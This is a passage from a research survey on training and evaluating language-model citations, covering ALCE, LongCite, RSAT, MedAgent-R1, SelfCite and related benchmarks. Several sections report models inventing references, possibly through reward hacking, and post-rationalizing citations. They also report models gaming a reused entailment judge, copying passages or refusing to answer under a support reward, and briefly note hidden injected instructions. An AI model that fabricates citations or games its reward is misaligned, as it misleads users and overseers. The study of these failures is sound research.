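- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not entail the statement and the statement's other citations are enough without it. The score for an answer is the average over its citations.

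Suppose the search for the invented Corvale Bridge returns three passages. Passage 1 gives the opening date, passage 2 gives 1934 as the year trams began to cross the bridge, and passage 3 gives 1958 as the year they stopped.

| Sentence in the answer | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931 [1][2]. | 1 | [1] scores 1. [2] scores 0, because it does not give the date and passage 1 is enough. |
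| Trams crossed it from 1934 to 1958 [2][3]. | 1 | Both score 1, because the sentence needs both passages. |
| It was the longest bridge in the county [1]. | 0 | [1] scores 0, because passage 1 does not mention length. |

Recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and precision is 3/5, or 0.60. Citation F1, their harmonic mean, is 2 × 0.67 × 0.60 / (0.67 + 0.60), or 0.63.

The precision rule can penalize citations that a reader might find useful. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives the example of a sentence with two claims, where one citation supports both and another supports only the second. ALCE counts the second citation as irrelevant. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CiteEval, a later benchmark, assesses citations against everything the system retrieved. This can reveal a better passage that the model failed to cite, but it still only compares texts.

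Like any entailment check, ALCE can't detect that a fact came from memory. Gao and colleagues tested a baseline in which ChatGPT answered ASQA's ambiguous factual questions without seeing any passages, and a search program then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. Citation recall was 26.7%, even though none of the passages could have influenced the answers.

Recall was 73.6% when ChatGPT had five passages and cited them itself. A model that writes from its passages tends to produce statements found in them, so a large rise in support is indirect evidence that a model relies on its input, but poor evidence about any single citation. The 26.7% also depends on how good the search program was, and a better one would have found support for more of the statements ChatGPT made from memory.

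Support can also rise without any change to the model. When Gao and colleagues sampled four answers per question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, average recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8%. Some of the gain was inevitable because they selected answers by the same score they reported, but human raters also found the citations better.

### How LongCite's training examples came about

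Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to cite single sentences in documents of up to 128,000 tokens. They generated the training examples automatically with GLM-4, a large model from Zhipu AI:

1. GLM-4 reads a document, writes a question about it and answers the question without citations.
2. A search program uses each sentence of the answer to find similar 128-token chunks of the document, about 40 in all. GLM-4 receives these chunks along with the finished answer and adds citations to them.
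3. GLM-4 rereads each cited chunk with its neighbours and picks out the sentences that support the statement.
4. The software discards the example if fewer than 20% of its statements have a citation.

LongCite started with 50,000 documents and ended up with 44,600 training examples. In each example, every sentence of the document has a number, and a citation gives a single number or a range. For instance, an answer about Canadian wastewater law cites two sentences on the Ontario Water Resources Act as [22-23].

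A model trained on these examples writes its citations in the same pass as its answer, but the citations it learns to imitate were added after the answers were written. GLM-4 had the document in its context when it answered, and the questions came from the document, so most statements probably depended on it. However, the examples don't record which sentence GLM-4 used. If it took a fact from sentence 80 and sentence 22 stated the fact more clearly, the label would probably cite sentence 22.

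Zhang and colleagues chose this order because GLM-4's answers got worse when it had to cite while answering. Their last step, the filter, is loosely connected to reliance, since they suspect that an answer with few citations draws on the model's internal knowledge. But the filter can only catch remembered statements that the document does not support, because a remembered fact that also appears in the document gets a citation like any other.

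### Format and support in the LongCite results

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on LongBench-Cite, a set of 1,000 questions in English and Chinese. GPT-4o scores the citations in place of the entailment model and gives credit for partial support. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with one example in its prompt, had an average citation F1 of 19.7, while LongCite-8B had 72.0. GPT-4o itself scored 65.6.

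The rise from 19.7 to 72.0 is not a before-and-after result for one model. LongCite-8B started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and not from the Instruct version, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. A set of comparisons with another base model, GLM-4-9B, is more informative. These are the scores on LongBench-Chat, the part of the benchmark with 50 real user queries:

| What GLM-4-9B trained on | Citation F1 |
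|---|---|
| The LongCite questions and answers without citations | 6.3 |
| The same answers, with citations chosen from separately retrieved sentences | 50.1 |
| LongCite examples without the final filter | 61.2 |
| The full LongCite data | 63.6 |

The model in the first row always produced malformed citations or none, so much of the jump to 50.1 must come from learning the format. The remaining 13.5 points come from better support, which better labels don't fully explain. Zhang and colleagues used both labelling methods to add citations to GLM-4's own answers, and the scores were close, at 62.8 for separately retrieved sentences and 65.8 for the LongCite method. They think the scattered numbers produced by separate retrieval, such as [3][7][15], are harder to learn than ranges. If so, the format affected how well the model learned to find support.

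LongCite-8B's F1 of 72.0 is also higher than the 65.8 of the method that labelled its training data, possibly because that method has to find support for a finished answer, while LongCite-8B can write statements that stay closer to the document. That would be a change in what the model writes, but LongCite-8B may just be better at choosing citations, and F1 can't distinguish the two.

The scores also depend heavily on the scoring method. For the same LongCite-8B answers on LongBench-Chat, citation F1 was 82.6 according to human annotators, 67.4 according to GPT-4o and 42.0 with ALCE's method. The annotators rated LongCite-8B above LongCite-9B, which was trained from GLM-4-9B, but ALCE's method reversed the order. F1 scores from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

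### Are the better answers evidence of reliance?

Zhang and colleagues also compared the correctness of answers with and without citation training. The control models trained on the same questions and answers with the citations removed, and GPT-4o rated all answers without their citation markers. Correctness was 71.7 with citation training and 67.6 without it for the Llama model, and 70.4 and 65.6 for GLM-4-9B. The Llama model gained most on summaries of government reports (63.0 against 54.4) and hardly at all on LongBench-Chat (69.0 against 68.6).

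Zhang and colleagues compared answers by hand and found that the citing model located evidence better and made fewer things up. It also drew on the whole document, whereas the control model relied too much on the beginning.

This is decent evidence that citation training changed how the models used the document as a whole, because a summary that covers all of a report has to depend on more of it. It is much weaker evidence that each statement depends more on the sentences it cites. The control model's summaries presumably also drew on the document, but on fewer parts of it, and wider coverage improves an answer even if the share of remembered facts stays the same.

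The citing model also received numbered sentences and an instruction to cite, while the control model received the plain document. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the citation numbers in the answer help the citing model keep track of which parts it has already covered. This is plausible, because each number can influence the statements after it. The gain would then come from the numbers serving as notes, whether or not each one names the true source of its statement. Training on the same answers with the citations shuffled, as Zhou and colleagues did with the closing lines in CREDIT, could test this. If correctness still rose, accurate citations would not be the cause.

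### Giving the marker a meaning

In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) changed the model as well as the data. They argue that in an ordinary language model, a marker such as [2] is a generic placeholder, only weakly linked to the passage it stands for. They replace it with a single token whose embedding, the vector that represents a token inside the model, is the average of the embeddings of all the tokens in passage 2. As the model writes, a small classifier determines whether a citation should come next. If so, the model cites the passage whose average embedding best matches its current internal state. An extra training term increases the attention from later words to earlier citation tokens.

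On ALCE, this method beat Front, an earlier model tuned to cite, by an average of 5.8% in citation F1 and 17.4% in correctness.

Neither change guarantees that a citation is causally grounded. C2-Cite chooses the marker by matching a passage to the statement, and a passage can match a statement that came from memory. The added attention runs from a marker to the text after it, so it might lead the model to keep using a passage it has just cited, but it doesn't affect the statement before the marker. I expect C2-Cite to do fairly well on the planted-words test, since four extra words barely change the average of a 100-word passage.

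Both papers evaluate their models on correctness and support. The most direct missing experiment is a causal test of one model before and after citation tuning. LongCite's control models would suit this test well because they were trained on the same answers as the citing models. A researcher could falsify facts in the documents and compare how often each model reports the false version, which works even for a model that doesn't cite. Removing the cited sentences from the citing model's input would then show whether its citations point to text that affected the answer. SelfCite, which trained LongCite-8B further, bases its reward on this kind of removal.

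### How models scored in 2026

Two benchmarks from May 2026 show how much answer accuracy and citation quality can differ. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDF documents averaging about 41 pages. The models received the documents as page images and had to answer each question and draw a box around the evidence. An answer counts toward strict attributed accuracy only if it is correct and the cited region either supports it or overlaps enough of the required evidence.

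| Model | Answer score (0–100) | Strict attributed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (best open model) | 72.3 | 22.5 |

The first three models answer about equally well, but their citations differ greatly. Imprecise boxes explain little of this difference, since they account for only 1% to 5% of failures. Image resolution matters more. Most open models received pages at reduced resolution, and halving the number of pixels cut Qwen3-VL-235B's strict accuracy from 22.5% to 11.8%, while its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8. But Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.4 both received full-resolution pages, so resolution can't explain the gap between them.

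CiteVQA uses a removal test only to build its answer key. Ma and colleagues hid one paragraph, table or figure at a time from a strong model and labelled it crucial if the model could no longer answer. The labels show what that model needed, which may differ from what the 20 tested models used. They also dropped questions that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without any document. Many of the correct answers with wrong boxes therefore probably did come from the document, and the model failed to report where, which is a different fault from post-rationalization.

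Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents that search the web and write cited reports. Their prompt enforced a citation format. Software then opened each link, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the text. These are five of the results:

| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
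| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing the models to search more, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%.

The low support scores partly reflect strict scoring. The judge treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, and fails any fact it is uncertain about. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that another benchmark put citation accuracy between 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The gap between relevance and support within one test is more reliable than the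 absolute scores.

Checking a claim against the linked page can also misjudge where the claim came from, as two cases in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) show. In the first, parts of a claim were missing from everything the agent had received, but the cited page discussed some of them, which suggests that the model already knew about them. The check would count those it found on the page as supported, although the agent had not received them from there. In the second, an agent wrote that an investment by the accounting firm PwC was about 0.5% of the firm's annual fee income. The figure came from documents the agent had read, but the agent cited only a press release that did not contain the figure. The check would mark this claim as unsupported, although the agent had a source.

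### When there is nothing to cite

The clearest evidence that training can improve the form of citations without improving their support comes from models given no passages to cite. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 12 open models on 900 questions about US case law, academic research and medicine. The models came from three families, each with a base, a supervised fine-tuned, a preference-tuned and a final version. In two of the families, the final version had been trained with RLVR. None of the models could search, so the study tests whether references exist, not whether a model relied on them.

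A third of the questions concerned real but obscure works. On these, the estimated share of answers with at least one invented reference rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final versions. Across all questions, most of the rise had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the odds of an invented reference were 10 times those of the base models. After preference tuning, the odds were 17 times those of the base models, and they stayed there in the final versions.

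The base models rarely cited anything, so their low rate doesn't show that they cited carefully. Only 5% of one base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% for its final version.

The prompt also had a large effect:

| Answers with an invented reference (estimated) | Neutral prompt | Prompt asks for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Models after further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

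Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a much smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the increase. When Naboulsi added three more models, the result for trained models held, but the one new base model, Qwen2.5-72B, also invented more references when asked to cite. An AI judge with web search identified the invented references. Its precision and recall were each about 80% when checked against one person's labels, so the differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the exact rates.

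Naboulsi suspected reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to track. A simple scorer that used only surface features of the citations rated the final version's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. This advantage almost vanished when both answers had the same number of citations, so it came mainly from citing more. The result shows that a carelessly designed reward could encourage a model to invent references, but it doesn't show that this happened.

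Contrary to the registered prediction, invented references did not increase most for the obscure works, where a real answer exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. This was true with both 12 and 15 models.

Naboulsi offers an alternative explanation, which is that training makes models more willing to follow instructions. A model that is told to supply two references but cannot look anything up may then invent them. The timing fits this explanation well, because most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates examples and involves no reward. The timing doesn't rule out reward hacking, though, since the example answers could have come from models trained with rewards. Naboulsi says a study would have to change the reward during training to separate the two explanations.

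## RSAT: learning the format of table-cell citations, then their support

RSAT is a method for training small language models to answer questions about tables. The first stage teaches the models the format of citations, and the second rewards citations that support the statements they are attached to. In *RSAT*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) scored six models after each stage, so the effects of the two stages can be seen separately. The models were Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion.

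### References to single cells

An RSAT model receives the table as text, with a label in front of each row. Rows and columns count from 0, and the header doesn't count as a row. Suppose a table lists three invented bridges:

| Row | Bridge (column 0) | Opened (column 1) | Length in metres (column 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Corvale | 1931 | 212 |
| 1 | Harrow | 1947 | 180 |
| 2 | Lindmouth | 1958 | 240 |

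If the question is how many years after the Corvale Bridge the Harrow Bridge opened, the model might write:

```json
{
  "reasoning_steps": [
    {"step": "The Corvale Bridge opened in 1931.", "cited_cells": [[0, 0], [0, 1]]},
    {"step": "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1947.", "cited_cells": [[1, 0], [1, 1]]},
    {"step": "The Harrow Bridge opened 16 years later.", "cited_cells": [[0, 1], [1, 1]]}
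  ],
  "answer": "16"
}
```

The reference [0, 1] means row 0, column 1, which holds 1931. A reader can check a step by looking at two cells, which is quicker than reading a passage. Each step's references come after its text, so they can influence only later steps and the final answer.

### Stage one: a thousand examples

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 1,000 example outputs for items from three public datasets. Software checked that each output was valid JSON, cited only cells inside the table, and had three or four steps. Claude rewrote the outputs that failed. Nothing checked whether the cited cells supported the steps. The models were then trained on 900 of the examples by supervised fine-tuning, and the other 100 were used for validation.

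These are average results on 500 test questions, before training and after each stage:

| Average over six models | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs in valid JSON | 38% | 99% | 99% |
| References to cells inside the table | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Support score | 0.03 | 0.224 | 0.826 |
| Answer score (word overlap, F1) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

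The support score comes from an entailment model, DeBERTa-v3-base. Given the values of the cells that a step cites, the model estimates the probability that the step follows from them. An output's score is the average over its steps, and a step without citations gets 0. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy call this score "faithfulness", but this report calls it support because it compares the text of a step with the text of the cited cells.

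SFT therefore taught the model the citation format almost completely, but only a little about citing cells that support its claims. The score of 0.224 doesn't mean that 78% of the citations were wrong, because by the published formula the entailment model receives only the cell values, without the column headings. For the first step above, it would receive "Corvale 1931", which doesn't strictly imply that the bridge opened in 1931, so a good citation can get a low score. Scoring Claude's own examples in the same way would help show how much of the shortfall comes from the measure.

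### Stage two: a reward with five terms

In the second stage each model wrote eight outputs for every training question, and a formula scored them:

R = answer + 0.3 × validity + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × parsimony + format

- **Answer** is the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1.
- **Validity** is the share of references that point to a cell inside the table.
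- **Support** is the score from the entailment model.
- **Parsimony** is 1 for a step with up to three cited cells. It falls in a straight line to 0 at eight cells, and the output gets the average over its steps.
- **Format** is −1 if the output is not valid JSON, and otherwise 0.

Suppose the entailment model gives the three steps about the bridges probabilities of 0.96, 0.94 and 0.50, with the lowest for the step that needs a subtraction. The average is 0.80. A second output has the same text, but every reference points to a cell in the Lindmouth row, and its average is 0.02. (The probabilities are invented.)

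| Term | Supported output | Same text, wrong cells |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 × validity | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 × support | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 × parsimony | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Format | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.90 | 1.51 |

The unsupported output still earns about four fifths of the reward, but the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each of the eight outputs relative to the group. It subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four outputs score 1.90 and four score 1.51, their adjusted rewards are +1 and −1, so training strongly favours supported citations even though the original gap was only 0.39.

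A model that remembered both dates and then cited the matching cells would also earn 1.90.

After 250 training steps on 500 questions, the average support score rose from 0.224 to 0.826. Scores for individual models ranged from 0.480 for the smallest Llama model to 0.977 for Qwen 7B. For example, on a test question about a concert tour, Qwen 7B cited 15 cells for a single step after SFT, covering five whole rows. After the second stage, it cited one date cell per step, which is far easier to check.

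### What the model learns without the support term

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy repeated the second stage for two models, leaving out one term of the reward at a time:

| Training | Qwen 7B support | Qwen 7B answer | Llama 8B support | Llama 8B answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.234 | 0.576 | 0.288 | 0.555 |
| Full reward | 0.977 | 0.619 | 0.972 | 0.647 |
| Without support | 0.117 | 0.635 | 0.031 | 0.638 |
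| Without parsimony | 0.952 | 0.612 | 0.899 | 0.626 |
| Without validity | 0.934 | 0.605 | 0.938 | 0.617 |

When trained without the support term, the models still wrote well-formed JSON with a few references to real cells, but their support scores fell below those of SFT alone. The remaining terms reward citing few cells, regardless of which ones, so training doesn't favor keeping the useful ones.

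The result also casts doubt on Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy's conjecture, offered to explain the SFT scores, that randomly chosen cells would score about 22%. They describe the citations of the models trained without the support term as essentially random too, but those citations scored 3% and 12%. SFT models cite more cells per step, which raises the odds of citing a supporting cell by chance, but they had probably also learned something about support.

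Removing the support term barely changed the answer scores. Llama 8B scored 0.647 with it and 0.638 without it, and Qwen 7B did slightly better without it. A model can therefore answer table questions about equally well whether it cites the right cells or nearly arbitrary ones. Without the support term, the models' answers came mostly from something other than the information in the cells they cited.

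### One entailment model as reward and judge

The same DeBERTa model supplied the reward during training and the support score afterwards. If it has a weakness, such as accepting any step that repeats the words in a cell, training will tend to exploit it, and the support score will rise even if the cited cells don't support the steps any better.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge this circularity but give two reasons to worry less about it. The first is the collapse from 0.97 to 0.03 without the support term. They argue that a model which was only gaming the score "would not require the faithfulness signal so critically". But a model learns to game a score because training rewards a high score, so without that reward the gaming would stop and the score would fall. Real improvement in support would also disappear without its reward, so the collapse is equally compatible with both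 explanations.

Their second reason is that answers improved along with support, by 0.09 on average. But answers improved nearly as much, or more, in the models trained without the support term (see the table above), so the gain most likely came from rewarding correct answers.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that a support reward can rise while answers based on text passages get worse. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO to increase the share of sentences that a checking model labels as supported. On ASQA, that share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the share of text copied from the passages also rose, from 39% to 73%. The average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the score for containing the correct short answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. A copied sentence is almost always supported, so copying is the easiest way to earn the reward.

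When Pham and colleagues penalized copying, the model instead declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. Their own method gives credit only to supported sentences that the model wrote itself and that say more than the question does. They tested it with a judge from a different model family and with human annotators. On questions that ask for explanations, the annotators found 24.8% of the trained Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% for the untrained model.

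A separate judge can detect when a model has learned the quirks of one checker, but it would not detect copying, because copied sentences are supported by the source. Detecting copying requires other measures, such as length and overlap with the source.

RSAT's answer term makes the worst of these outcomes unlikely, since empty answers would lose reward, and the answer scores did rise. But the outputs shrank from about 250 tokens to between 71 and 211, and some models wrote a single reasoning step where Claude's examples had three or four. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy attribute this to the parsimony term, but the term's formula counts only the cells in each step and doesn't reward having fewer steps.

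The support term may be a better explanation. In the bridge example, deleting the third step raises the average support from 0.80 to 0.95 and the total reward from 1.90 to 1.975. That step contains the subtraction, which a reader would most want to see. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy say that a human evaluation is still needed, and it should cover what the steps leave out as well as whether the cells support them.

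### Changing a cell and asking again

Even a perfect support score would not show whether the model used the cells. Researchers have mostly applied value substitution to text passages, but it suits tables especially well because a cell is small, its fact often appears nowhere else in the table, and software can compute the new correct answer.

In the bridge table, a researcher could change 1931 to 1921 and check whether the first step changes to match and the answer becomes 26. The researcher should also change a cell that the model did not cite, such as the length of the Lindmouth Bridge, and check that the answer stays the same.

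Running this test after SFT, after the full training, and after training without the support term would show whether the reward changed anything besides the citations. Plausibly, all three models would follow the table equally well when they answer, but only the fully trained one would cite the cells its answer depends on. That would be a gain in causal grounding, even if the model relied on the table no more than before.

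Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, provide much of the method. They made a second version of a football database, changing facts such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' birth dates. They then asked models 214 matched questions about each version and told them to use only the tables.

| Correct answers | Real values | Changed values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 90% | 80% |
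| Qwen3.5-9B | 84% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lookups across several tables | 78% | 35% |

The last row suggests that a model similar to the largest one in RSAT often answers from memory when it conflicts with the table. This gives reason to doubt that a matching cell was the source, particularly since RSAT's tables come from Wikipedia. Wang and Liu read some of the explanations and found many that appealed to real-world knowledge, but the evidence is not conclusive because they have not yet counted how many wrong answers match the original values. They also tested answers rather than citations.

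### Why the post-hoc baseline failed

The experiments mainly compared RSAT with a post-hoc method. In that method, the model first reasoned and answered in ordinary text, then received a second prompt asking it to match its reasoning to table cells in JSON. Only 12% of this method's results were valid, and the rates for Qwen 3B and Llama 8B were 0.4% and 4%. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy conclude that models must cite while they reason, and that small models lack the working memory to add references later.

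The failures don't support such a broad conclusion. Depending on the model, between 76% and nearly 100% of the outputs were empty or contained no JSON, so most outputs couldn't test the choice of cells. A lack of capacity should hurt the smallest models most, yet Llama 1B produced valid JSON five times as often as Llama 8B. Larger models wrote longer free text in the second pass, which looks more like a failure to follow the format than a lack of capacity.

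The comparison with RSAT is also unequal, because the RSAT models had trained on the JSON format and the post-hoc models had not. A fairer comparison is between the post-hoc method and untrained models that cited while reasoning. The latter produced valid JSON 38% of the time, so the second pass made the format harder to follow. But the scores suggest that invalid outputs count as 0. If so, average support among valid outputs was about 0.10 for the post-hoc method and 0.09 for citing while reasoning.

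A better baseline would train the second pass on a few hundred examples, or use software that prevents the model from writing invalid JSON. Another approach is to split the work among several agents, as *TraceBack* (2026) does to find the smallest set of cells that supports a finished answer.

### MedAgent-R1: no support, no credit for the answer

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) made support a condition for most of the reward. Its agent, trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searches medical guidelines, a drug and disease database, and research abstracts. It then writes a summary of the evidence, in which each claim should cite a numbered search result, and ends with an answer. Unlike RSAT's SFT examples, MedAgent-R1's also had to pass an entailment check.

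During reinforcement learning, an entailment model checks every claim against the results it cites. If any claim scores 0.7 or less, the agent gets no credit for a correct answer:

R = answer × gate + 0.2 × search relevance + 0.5 × support − 0.1 × share of search budget used

The gate is 1 if all the claims pass and 0 if any fails, in which case the support term becomes −0.5. An agent that answers correctly after two relevant searches out of a budget of eight, with an average support of 0.95, earns 1 + 0.2 + 0.475 − 0.025, or 1.65. If one claim fails, it earns 0 + 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.025, or −0.075. In RSAT, a correct answer with useless citations still earned 1.51.

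| Training | Correct answers | Claims without a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Reward without the support check | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% |
| Full reward minus the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% |

Rewarding only the answers made the citations worse. In one example, the agent justified a correct drug recommendation with trial results from memory, and confused a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths with the 14% reduction in major cardiac events. The full reward improved the citations without reducing accuracy, and the gate accounted for part of the improvement.

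These figures are more credible than RSAT's because the judge was GPT-5.5, not the entailment model used in training. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the figures for the two most important reward conditions were 32.5% without the check and 5.2% with the full reward. Two physicians who read 300 claims found a similar gap. Chen and colleagues also checked for copying and found only slightly more overlap with the sources than after SFT (0.34 against 0.31). So a support reward can produce support that independent judges recognize.

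#### The guard against citing everything

Each claim needs only one supporting citation to pass, so an agent could improve its chances by attaching many results to every claim. The penalty for using up the search budget is supposed to discourage this, but removing it raised the share of unsupported claims only slightly, from 4.7% to 5.8%.

MedAgent-R1 may still have over-cited, because its penalty applies to searches rather than citations. An agent with four results can attach all four to each claim without being penalized. The evaluation wouldn't detect this, because it accepts a claim if any one of its citations supports it. RSAT directly limits the number of cells cited per step. Without that limit, models cited five or six cells per step instead of one or two. A score such as ALCE's citation precision, which penalizes unnecessary citations, would show whether MedAgent-R1 needs a similar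 limit.

#### Replacing the evidence

Chen and colleagues also ran a test of reliance, which RSAT lacks. They swapped all the search results for results from unrelated questions and measured how many answers were still correct:

| Training | Normal results | Results from other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Reward without the support check | 74.6% | 69.4% |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 58.5% |

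This test used a sample of 800 questions, yet its normal scores are identical to the averages on the full test sets, so the exact drops may be unreliable. The last column, which avoids that problem, shows that with useless evidence the fully trained agent did 11 points worse than the agent trained without the support check. Rewarding support therefore seems to have made the answers depend more on the search results, although the reward only compares texts.

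This may have happened because the agent learned to take its answers from the evidence. Or the agent may still know many of the answers but have learned not to give them without a passage to cite, which is encouraged by the instruction in its prompt to say when evidence is insufficient. In that case, the evidence affects whether the agent answers, but the answer comes from what it already knew. Counting how often the agent declined, and how often it gave a wrong answer suggested by the unrelated results, would help distinguish these explanations.

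The test also replaces everything at once, so it can't show whether a claim depended on the particular result it cites. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their method can enforce support but not causal influence.

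## SelfCite: rewarding citations whose removal makes the answer less likely

RSAT and MedAgent-R1 reward a citation when a second model judges that the cited text supports the statement. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its reward on the removal test. The reward is higher when the model assigns its statement a low probability without the cited sentences and a high probability with only those sentences. The idea comes from ContextCite, which measures influence without training the model.

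### ContextCite: estimating influence from random removals

*ContextCite* starts from an answer the model has already written and estimates how much each sentence of the input contributed to a chosen statement:

1. The software keeps or removes each input sentence at random, with equal chances, and computes the probability that the model would still write the statement.
2. It repeats this with different random selections, typically 32 times.
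3. It converts each probability p to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and is therefore easier to predict with a linear formula.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the logit from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its influence score.

The fitting method, LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it lets a small number of runs cover a long text. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. The same runs can be used for every statement in the answer.

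Random removal copes better with repeated facts than removing one passage at a time. Suppose two passages give the opening date of the invented Corvale Bridge, and the model writes "1931" with probability 0.96 if it has both, 0.95 with only passage 1, 0.94 with only passage 2, and 0.05 with neither. Removing passage 1 alone gives a score of 0.02. But about a quarter of ContextCite's runs lack both passages, and the low probability in those runs raises both weights. If we ignore the shrinkage from LASSO, the weight of passage 1 is the average logit with it minus the average logit without it:

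(3.18 + 2.94) / 2 − (2.75 − 2.94) / 2 = 3.16

Passage 2 gets 2.97, so both copies receive substantial credit. The advantage shrinks with more copies, because with five copies only one run in 32 lacks them all. The linear model also wrongly predicts that removing one copy would have a large effect. *ContextCite* acknowledges that the linear model may fail when many sentences contain the same information.

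To test the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's probability fell. On three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat four alternatives, including removing sentences one at a time and using the model's attention weights. It also detects text that influences an answer without supporting it. When an attacker hid instructions in the input, ContextCite gave them the highest score more than 95% of the time.

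The method can miss the evidence for statements that follow from earlier ones. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", removing the birth year from the input has little effect on how likely the model is to give his age, since the year is still in the answer's first sentence. SelfCite has the same problem because it also keeps the earlier part of the answer in place when it scores a statement.

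### Probability drop plus probability hold

SelfCite scores a whole citation at once. Write s for the statement, C for the full context, E for the cited sentences and C∖E for everything else in the context. The reward has two parts:

drop = log p(s | C) − log p(s | C∖E)

hold = log p(s | E) − log p(s | C)

The drop is a necessity score, which is high if the statement becomes much less probable without the cited sentences. The hold is a sufficiency score, which is near or above zero if the cited sentences alone keep the statement about as probable as before. When the two are added, log p(s | C) cancels:

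reward = log p(s | E) − log p(s | C∖E)

A citation scores well if the statement is more probable given only the cited sentences than given only the other sentences. Computing this score requires two runs of the model, but no human labels or outside judge.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the reward with a question about why cacti have spines. The model assigns its statement a probability of 0.97 with the full context, 0.01 without the cited sentences and 0.98 with only those sentences. In natural logarithms, the drop is 4.57 and the hold is 0.01, so the reward is 4.58.

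The drop in probability accounts for nearly all of the reward in this example, but it fails when more than one passage states the fact. The table uses the bridge example again, with invented probabilities and a third passage, about the town's market, that doesn't mention the date.

| Citation | Probability with only the cited text | Probability with everything else | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
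| [1] | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| [1][2] | 0.96 | 0.05 | 2.95 | 0.00 | 2.95 |
| [3] | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.00 | −2.95 | −2.95 |

Citing passage 1 scores barely better than citing the market passage on the drop alone. The hold separates them, because passage 1 is enough to supply the date and the market passage is not. The reward is highest when the model cites both copies, which is useful to a reader who wants to see all the evidence. But citing both would also earn the highest reward if the model had taken the date from passage 1 and ignored passage 2, so the reward doesn't show which copy the model used.

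The hold also has a weakness, because a passage can make a statement probable when it stands alone even if the model did not use it in the full context. The hold is therefore close to a measure of how well the passage supports the statement, based on the model's own probabilities.

#### Remembered facts

If the model learned the date during training, all the probabilities are high and the rewards are all close to zero. Suppose the model writes "1931" with probability 0.96 given only passage 1, 0.93 given every passage except passage 1, 0.97 given the full context and 0.92 given no passages. Citing passage 1 earns log 0.96 − log 0.93, or 0.03. Citing nothing earns log 0.92 − log 0.97, or −0.05.

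A score of 0.03 is a sign that the passage hardly mattered, though removal-based scores are generally poor at detecting when a model answers from memory. SelfCite keeps the highest-reward citation among the candidates for a statement, however small that reward is, so it would choose a citation of passage 1 over no citation. If the statement came from memory, SelfCite is in effect choosing the best post-rationalization.

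### Choosing a citation and training on the choice

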